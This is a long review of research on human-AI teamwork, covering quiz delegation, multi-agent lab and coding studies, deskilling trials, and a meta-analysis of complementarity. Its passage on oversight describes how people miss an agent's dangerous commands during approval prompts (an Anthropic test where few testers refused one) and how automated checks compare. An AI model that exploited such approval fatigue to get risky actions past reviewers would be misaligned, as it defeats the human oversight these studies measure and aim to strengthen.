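*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both delegation and advice with the same people. In 24 matches of a team quiz, 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a moderator read out clues that became steadily easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and no one on it could try that question again. Between questions, teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. Leaving an AI unmuted was a form of delegation, because it could answer before anyone checked.

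Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. They achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and the AI's behaviour in advance. These gains are estimates, because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not interrupted first.

The teams' timing was poor. Only 9% of their decisions to mute came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost them points. The other 18% came about ten questions too early on average, in games of 20 questions.

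On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Choosing a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%, and choosing a correct answer whenever either the players or the AIs had proposed one would have scored 81.2%. The players did slightly better than that because they sometimes found a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed at first.

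This result is evidence against a general preference for splitting the work. When the players started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct one from the AI only 3.9% of the time. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. A quiz may favour joint judgement, because experts can often recognise an answer they could not recall. The organisers had also chosen questions to suit the different strengths of people and AI. Splitting is probably more likely to work better where answers are hard to check.

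The tournament also raises doubts about using confidence to divide cases. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as chance. The scores came from systems built by different people, so 90% from one might have meant the same as 60% from another. A single AI's scores could still rank its own cases usefully, but a designer would need to test this before relying on a split like the one in the example.

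### When the division changes during the work

An AI agent may work for hours on a job that, unlike a quiz question, isn't fully defined at the start. The person and the agent then have to decide who does what as the parts of the job become clear.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully recorded case of this kind. One scientist and a group of AI agents used X-rays to map films of tiny crystals in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next, while the scientist set the goals and changed them during the work. According to an automated audit of the transcripts, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but proposed about a fifth of the ideas and made about a third of the later decisions on ideas. The amount each partner writes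 is therefore a poor measure of its share of the work.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much independence they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Developers gave agents more independence in testing than in planning on average, but some supervised testing closely and others let the agent plan alone. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from individual developers making different choices for different activities. Even so, a single list like Fitts's, which divides work by type of task, is unlikely to suit everyone.

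Adding people who can help does not guarantee a better result. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent answered archaeology questions from data files, either alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. Each colleague was a language model instructed to act as a data analyst or a researcher. How well such simulated users represent people is a separate dispute. The table shows average performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

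| Team | Without added structure | With added structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent alone** | 0.71 | – |
| **Agent and data analyst** | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| **Agent and researcher** | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| **Agent and both colleagues** | 0.63 | 0.76 |

In the structured teams, members first wrote down who knew what and what evidence an answer would need. They then decided which actions needed approval and from whom. One task was to find the century in which copper first peaked. In an unstructured team, the analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to wait for it and settled on the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. In a structured team, the analyst checked the method before the agent calculated the answer.

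The clearest result is that structure raised the largest team's score from 0.63 to 0.76. The structured teams sent three times as many messages but took about the same number of other actions. Their lead over the agent alone is about the size of each score's standard error, so it may be due to chance. All the members ran on the same language model, so the colleagues had different instructions but no knowledge that the agent lacked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm from poor coordination than of the value of human expertise.

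Kotalwar and colleagues also measured how evenly team members took the initiative, on a scale from 0 (one member started everything) to 1 (all members started things equally often). An even split is not a reliable sign of success. In the team with a researcher, writing down responsibilities without requiring approvals raised this score from 0.37 to 0.69, but performance was slightly lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.68.

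### Measuring the cost to people

People who see division of work as the main question need to measure human effort as well as results. The simplest measure is the number of interventions, or how many times a person corrects the AI, stops it or takes over. For agents that use websites, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines intervention frequency as the number of interventions divided by all steps, human and agent, and intervention intensity as the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. If an agent takes 40 steps and its user takes over twice, for ten steps in all, the frequency is 2 in 50 and the intensity is 10 in 40. The paper also measures the handback rate, which is how often the user returns control to the agent after an intervention. A low rate may mean that users have given up on the agent.

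These measures do not show how long an intervention takes, so evaluators also count human minutes. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), AI agents rewrote programs in a safer language. Each program needed 1 to 11 interventions of about five minutes each, or roughly 5 to 55 minutes of a person's time. Of the 29 interventions, 17 clarified the task or the way of working, and only six corrected an agent that had gone off track. Clearer instructions at the start might have saved much of this time. A full count would also include the time people spend watching, waiting and reviewing.

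Time spent does not measure how tiring the work is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

Improvement per intervention is the gain in quality divided by the number of interventions. In the running example, 500 human judgements raise the number of correct answers from 800 to 850, or one extra for every ten judgements. Suppose 45 of the 50 extra correct answers come from the 200 cases on which the AI is least sure. The other 300 judgements then add five correct answers, or one for every 60. At a minute per case, the team could save five hours of work by giving up those five answers.

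Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, include this measure in a framework for evaluating an analyst and an AI agent who design charts together. It has five parts, which the researchers call axes. Two are complementarity and appropriate reliance, and the second also covers whether the pair explores enough options. The other three are:

- **Efficiency:** how many interventions the pair needs, and how much each one improves the result.
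- **Knowledge retention:** whether the agent needs less correction in later sessions.
- **Agency, trust and load:** how much control the analyst feels, how well their trust fits the agent, and how demanding the work is.

The last of these requires a questionnaire, while software can calculate the other four axes from the session record. Li and Nakahara tested those four on a simulated analyst looking for the sensor readings that best predict failures in a semiconductor factory. Charts improved quickly at first, but gains levelled off after about eight interventions. When the agent kept the analyst's earlier judgements, the number of interventions needed to reach a target fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. Without this memory, the number rose from 1.95 to 2.47, so later sessions had not simply become easier.

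The pair did better than either member alone in about 35% of the settings tested, and in all of these the analyst knew few or none of the relevant sensors. Giving more weight to readability and scale in the quality score raised the share to 67%. The researchers programmed the analyst's behaviour, so the test shows that the measures detect known differences, but not that they are useful with real analysts.

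Handover errors are mistakes made when work passes between partners. The audit by Luthra and colleagues suggests a way to count them by recording who introduced, caught and fixed each error. In one case, the team had set a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist later noticed on a plot that measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the program. The scientist also made mistakes, including a value off by a factor of ten, which the lead agent caught. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Three sessions with one scientist cannot establish a typical rate, but they show how much an evaluator could miss by testing each partner separately.

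### When few interventions mean inattention

A fall in interventions may mean that the AI is doing better work or that people have stopped paying attention. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

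Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions when asked to approve them. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful in real projects.

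In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do not approve everything automatically. The high approval rate does not prove that they are careless, because most of the actions are probably harmless.

Someone can also be careful about one part of the work and not another. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an agent has deleted data or read a password along the way.

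Different measures of supervision can also lead to opposite conclusions. Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. An evaluator would conclude that experienced users supervised less or more than new users depending on whether the evaluator counted only approvals or only interruptions.

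Interruptions are also a small part of the corrections people make. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

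When agents wrote virtually all the code in a session, 65% of their output survived into the version users saved, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better work or less scrutiny. The agent-written code introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the joint code, which suggests less scrutiny was at least part of the reason. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

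An evaluator can't tell good work from inattention without knowing how often help was necessary. *Everything but the Software* (2026) distinguishes the human intervention rate, the share of work cycles in which the AI received corrective help, from the intervention-demand rate, the share that required it. Suppose a person helps in 2% of cycles. If 2% needed help, they may have caught every problem, but if 10% needed it, they missed most of them. In real work, someone has to review the cycles afterward to determine how many needed help. Planting a known error, as in Anthropic's experiment, avoids this review because the evaluator already knows when the person should step in.

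That experiment also suggests that people and software can divide the work of checking the AI's actions. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, but the small gain from adding human approval is a reason to ask people for approval less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI companies and policymakers tell users to audit and double-check AI systems without giving them the means to do it well. People's attention may be more useful when an agent presents a plan than when it has already asked for permission dozens of times.

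## The view that people must stay skilled and in charge

Asking someone to approve an agent's plan is useful only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. Some researchers worry that people gradually lose this ability as they work with AI. They see the loss of human skill as the central problem of human-AI collaboration, and they judge a team partly by what its human members can still do alone.

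A team's score with the AI present does not measure how the person's own skill is changing. A pupil who hands in perfect homework may have learned the method or copied every answer. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, borrows a distinction from psychology between performance, how well someone does during practice, and learning, the change that persists after a delay and under new conditions. Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, so an assistant that removes the effort may also reduce how much the person learns.

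People also need to stay skilled to oversee AI, because someone who can no longer do a task will struggle to check whether an AI has done it properly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) emphasise finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind it as skills for programmers who supervise AI. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less.

Suppose the person in the running example works with the AI for six months. Their unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, but the team still gets 78% right because they now rely on the AI more. An evaluator who tested only the team would see no change, while one who measured augmentation would see an improvement, because the person's decline has widened the team's lead over the person alone from 8 points to 14.

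### Testing people without the AI

The basic measure is unaided performance, which researchers test before people use the AI and again after taking it away. A delayed test shows whether people retain what they learned, and unfamiliar problems show whether they can transfer it. Researchers also measure persistence, or how readily people give up.

These tests need supervision. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of participants in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot despite explicit warnings. Fan describes a learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve. Their results rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

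### A few minutes of help

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials with sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people and analysed results from 1,058. In two trials, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then did three more without it. The second of these is the trial described earlier, in which the assisted group did worse once the AI was gone. Participants who had asked the AI for answers also did worse than they had on a test at the start.

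The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered five questions with access to either GPT-5 or a panel of test-taking tips, then three with neither. The AI group got 76% of the last three right, and the other group got 89%. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.73, so the true effect could be slight or fairly large.

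Participants could also skip questions. The AI group skipped 8% of the final reading questions and the other group skipped 1%, also a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Skipping therefore accounts for about half of the 13-point gap in correct answers, and wrong answers account for the rest. In the second fraction trial, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do.

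Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trials are good evidence that access to the AI caused the later drop. The first trial is the weakest because it had no test at the start and its rule for excluding participants could have made the groups unequal. None of the trials shows a lasting loss of skill, because participants took the final test immediately. Missed practice may explain part of the drop in the fraction trials, where one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one that the unassisted group had worked through alone. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they could give up without losing money and had less reason to persist than a nurse calculating a dose.

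### Students and programmers learning something new

Longer experiments with students also found harm, but the harm depended on how the AI helped. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about a thousand high-school mathematics students an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and about the same on the exam.

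The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not measurably improve learning. Hints can therefore more than double a student's practice score without making the student any more capable than practising alone would have.

Some harm lasts for weeks. In a randomised trial of 120 students that Fan cites, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, reports a three-month experiment with more than 200 chess students. All received automatic tips during games, but half could also ask for help whenever they liked. That half improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%, and the gap persisted in tests weeks later. By the end, the students who could ask for help were requesting the best move every three or four moves, although they told interviewers they knew it was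 bad for them. Every student had AI help, so the experiment does not show how either group would have done without any.

In an experiment that Anthropic supported, Shen and Tamkin studied professionals learning on the job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

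The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. It did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers would need to supervise an AI. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

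Participants were told to finish as fast as possible and took the quiz straight afterwards. Someone who expected to use Trio for years might have studied the AI's code more carefully. The experiment also measured how well programmers learned something new, so it is weak evidence about whether they would lose skills they already had.

The four programmers who delegated everything to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. But participants chose how to use the AI, as in Liu and colleagues' second trial, so these results don't show that people should ask an AI for explanations instead of answers. Random assignment shows only the effect of having the assistant. To measure the effect of using it in a particular way, researchers would have to assign how people use it, as Bastani and colleagues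 partly did by giving some students only hints.

Studies in which people choose whether to use AI at all have the same weakness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who did not. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and separated those who seemed to use AI instead of practice from those who used it alongside practice. Reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill only in the first group. Even with this large sample, the study cannot show that the way they used AI caused the difference.

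### Experienced doctors

The colonoscopy study described earlier concerns skills that people already have, as each of its doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to a specialist summary (Zhou, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*), four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted procedures from the three months after. The rate at which doctors found precancerous growths fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

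Zhou cites an experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes around the screen less when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when there isn't one.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the AI was responsible. No group of doctors went without AI over the same months, so another change at the clinics could have caused the result. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The result is more striking, however, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have these growths.

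A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
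| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For experienced doctors, the estimate was precise enough to make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore come from a habit of attention that fades once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' underlying skill, but patients could still be affected at a clinic that keeps switching between working with and without AI.

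The Norwegian trial had no group without AI either. Inexperienced doctors normally improve over time, so these doctors might have improved more without AI. Some of them also did few procedures in the last phase.

### Telling amplification from delegation

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida try to combine team performance and human skill in one set of metrics. They call a collaboration amplification if the team beats both of its members and the person's own ability stays the same or improves. In delegation, the person hands over more and more of the reasoning and their ability declines. With H, A and T again standing for the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, the four metrics are:

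- **Cognitive Amplification Index:** CAI* = (T − max(H, A)) / max(H, A)
- **Dependency Ratio:** D = A / T
- **Human Reliance Index:** HRI = 1 − D
- **Human Cognitive Drift Rate:** HCDR = (H at the later test − H at the earlier test) / time between the tests

In the running example, CAI* is −0.025, D is 1.03 and HRI is −0.03, both at the start and after six months. Only the drift rate, at −1 percentage point a month, shows a problem. Di Santi and Florida propose making the team as good as possible, provided this rate does not fall below zero.

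The drift rate is the most useful of the four. When the AI is the stronger partner, the other three all express the same comparison between the team and the AI. The Dependency Ratio does not measure how much someone depends on the AI. In the earlier example, the stubborn person follows the AI in 80 of 300 disagreements and the deferential person in 280, yet both have a ratio of 1.03. The paper's rough guide counts ratios from 0.8 to 1 as "AI-dominated", but with an AI that is right 80% of the time, no team can score below 0.8, even if it gets every case right.

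Di Santi and Florida tested the metrics only on simulated people, whose skills grew or shrank according to rules the researchers wrote. Under the original rules, no simulated team beat both of its members, because a person who used the AI produced work of the same standard as the AI's. After the researchers added a bonus for combining human and AI ability, the team beat both members in 556 of 1,215 runs. These results show how the metrics respond to the assumptions, but not what happens to real workers.

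The simulation also shows a weakness in the drift rate. Simulated people who delegated everything ended with very little skill, yet their average drift was −0.0004, far smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers calculated it near the end, when there was probably little skill left to lose. An evaluator should therefore compare people with their level before they had the AI, and preferably also with similar people who never had it. The first comparison alone would pass a trainee who improves slowly with AI, even if they would have improved quickly without it.

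### Being in charge

Agency, meaning a person's control over what happens, is harder to measure than skill. Li and Nakahara's framework uses a questionnaire to measure the feeling of control. Fan cites Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), who note that researchers often infer agency from behaviour instead of measuring it directly. For example, they might count how often someone overrides the AI, but a person who never does may be powerless or may agree with it.

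Fan also separates the authority to decide from the work of thinking. A manager who approves every paragraph of an AI-written report has full authority but may have done none of the thinking. When software chooses every exercise for a pupil, the pupil may still do all of the thinking, despite having little authority. An evaluator could ask people whether they felt able to change the outcome, and separately record who planned, produced, checked and corrected the work.

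The chess experiment shows why these need separate measures. Students who could ask for help at any time had more choice than the others, but many said this option made the experience less enjoyable. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button."

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Critics of this view point out that people have always given up skills when tools made them unnecessary. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet may be slower at adding up columns by hand than an accountant in 1950, but few clients would mind. A test of old skills also misses new ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents. These are the developers'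 own accounts, and they do not show what the developers could do without the AI.

Liu and colleagues reply that fractions and reading are foundations for other skills. Someone who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator can do the sums. This argument is strong for children but weaker for adults who have already learned algebra.

AI can also teach. In a supervised trial of 211 people (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, summarised by Fan), access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025)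 reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

So a fall in unaided performance is not enough to show harm. In the running example, unaided accuracy could fall from 70% to 64% in very different ways:

| | At the start | Less harmful loss | More harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
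| **Both right** | 600 | 540 | 600 |
| **Only the AI right** | 200 | 260 | 200 |
| **Only the person right** | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| **Both wrong** | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| **Person's total** | 700 | 640 | 640 |
| **Ceiling** | 900 | 900 | 840 |

In the less harmful case, the person can no longer judge 60 cases that the AI gets right anyway, much as the accountant now adds more slowly. In the more harmful case, they can no longer correct the AI in 60 of the 100 cases where they once could. An evaluator can tell which has happened by testing people without the AI on cases that it gets wrong.

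Even the first kind of loss matters if the AI becomes unavailable, if a new version makes different mistakes, or if people need practice on easy cases to stay good at hard ones. A useful experiment would randomly assign workers to one of three groups for several months: no AI, AI, or AI with regular practice working without it. Researchers would test everyone at the start, at the end and some weeks later, using routine work, unfamiliar cases and planted AI errors. They should also measure how long people take to regain a lost skill. An accountant whose spreadsheet fails can relearn long division in an afternoon, but a doctor who needs months of practice to find growths unaided cannot regain that skill in time for the next patient.

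## What a team should be compared with when the AI is the stronger partner

Keeping people skilled takes time and money, and an employer may reasonably ask why it should pay for that if the AI would do better without them. The answer depends on what the employer compares the team with. The usual test for complementarity is whether the team outperforms the better partner working alone. As AI improves, that partner is more often the AI, and many teams fail the test.

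A team can improve and still fall further behind the AI working alone. Suppose a new version of the AI in the running example gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right instead of 800, and the person using its advice gets 860 instead of 780. The AI's help now adds 160 correct answers to the person's score instead of 80, but the team is 40 answers behind the AI instead of 20.

Researchers who use the AI alone as the baseline would conclude that the person should stop judging these cases. Others think this is the wrong comparison if the law requires a person to decide, or if the few errors that people prevent are the most serious ones.

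### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence on this dispute is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The researchers started with 5,126 papers and kept only original experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. This left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many of them tested several kinds of team or measured performance in several ways, so there were 370 results to pool.

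The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so the researchers needed a common unit. They used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the amount that individual scores vary:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small experiments, which tend to exaggerate gaps. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. Suppose 20 people working alone average 70%, another 20 working with an AI average 78%, and s is 10 points. Then J is 0.98 and g is 0.78. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative g means the team did worse than the baseline.

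Hedges' g does not show how many more answers a team gets right. If individual scores varied twice as much, the same 8-point gain would give a g of only 0.39.

| Comparison | Results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and person alone** | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| **Team and better partner** | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks only | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
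| Creation tasks only | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI is the better partner | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person is the better partner | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The last four rows also compare the team with its better partner. If individual scores varied by 10 points, the average team would score about 6 points higher than the person alone and about 2 points lower than the better partner.

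In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Humans and AI* (2024), lists spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples. In creation tasks, people produce something open-ended, such as a picture or a summary. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes many routine parts that an AI can do well, such as filling in the details of a picture. In one experiment, however, people who edited an AI's summaries scored lower for quality (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8).

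Results differed most by which partner was stronger. Teams typically beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and lost to the AI when the AI was better. Yet the improvement over the person working alone was larger when the AI was the stronger partner (g = 0.74) than when it was the weaker one (g = 0.40). The ranking of these two groups of teams therefore reverses depending on whether they are compared with their better member or with the person alone.

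Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right and the team got 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% and the team got 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The review scores fit this explanation. Guessing would get about 50% right, so many of the reviews that people got right and the AI got wrong were probably lucky guesses, and people can't tell in advance which of their guesses will be right.

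This helps explain the pattern, but the pattern has many exceptions. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation among the results, so most of it came from real differences among the teams. The team did better than both partners in 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy in decision tasks. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how the partners divide the work. Only three experiments fixed a division of work in advance, too few to establish whether doing so helps.

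The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if the team beat the person alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have used AI systems like today's. For 65 of the 370 results, the researchers supplied the AI's answers themselves instead of using a real system. The average difference in performance between the team and its better partner rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have become better at designing teams, although the later averages are too uncertain to show that teams had started to beat both partners.

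### Newer studies with different baselines

A more recent experiment shows that a human-AI team can also fail to outperform people working without AI when the people are much stronger than the AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 288 researchers who checked published findings in social science. The organisers randomly assigned them to 103 teams that either worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. Each team tried to reproduce a paper's results, looked for errors in its code and proposed further analyses to test whether its findings held up.

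Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results and AI-assisted teams 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-led teams reproduced 37% and took longer. The assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most other measures, but they found significantly fewer major coding errors. Based on the pattern in the meta-analysis, people this far ahead of the AI should have gained from its help, but these researchers showed no measurable gain.

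The 37% figure is probably out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) appeared in the same month, and Brodeur and colleagues call their AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do. The AI-led teams also included people, so the result was not quite a test of AI alone.

Brodeur and colleagues add that even a 37% success rate could be useful where nobody has the time or money to check papers by hand. In that case, the alternative to the AI is no check at all, so a journal that cannot afford human reviewers for its authors' code would learn little from comparing the AI with a team that includes them.

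In medicine, the AI is now often the stronger partner. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study published in April in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from a Boston emergency department. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of a system called MAI-DxO. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

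*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals each finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO uses one AI model to play five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading diagnosis or avoiding expensive tests.

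No doctor in this comparison worked with MAI-DxO, so the study provides baselines for the doctor alone and the AI alone, but no team score to compare with them. It does show how hard the AI-alone baseline has become to beat. If a doctor working with MAI-DxO got 75% of the hard cases right, that would be more than double the doctor's score alone, but the team would still fail the test for complementarity because the AI alone scores higher.

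Complementarity would also have little room to improve the result. MAI-DxO gets 17% of the hard cases wrong. If doctors were right on 36% of those, as they were on the hard cases overall, an ideal selector would gain about 6 points and reach 89%. It would gain less if the cases the AI gets wrong are also unusually hard for doctors.

Even a person's score without AI depends on what other help they have. According to Park Jeong-min (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, doctors without reference materials got 22% of the hard cases right, 14 percentage points lower than doctors who could use textbooks and web search. Park also reports a criticism that the doctors were generalists, although specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult. A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs to compare it with the doctors who would otherwise see the patient.

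### What a weaker partner can still add

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall may still have evidence the AI lacks. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a person gives an 80% chance that it is no. The AI's odds are 1.5 to 1 for yes, and the person's are 4 to 1 for no. If both confidence scores are accurate and the partners use separate evidence, the combined odds are 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1 for no, which is a 73% chance. If the AI instead gave a 95% chance of yes, its odds of 19 to 1 would outweigh the person's, and the combined chance of yes would be about 83%.

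Software can do this calculation without asking the person to judge the AI. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and GPT-4 had changed the results in the other. In total, 171 neuroscience experts made 503 judgements about which one was real. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 did the same task and were more accurate than the experts on average.

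They then fitted a logistic regression to cases with known answers to learn how much weight to give each partner's confidence. Adding a human judgement improved all seven combinations of the three models. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. The method also improved recognition of objects in distorted photographs, although confidence made no difference there.

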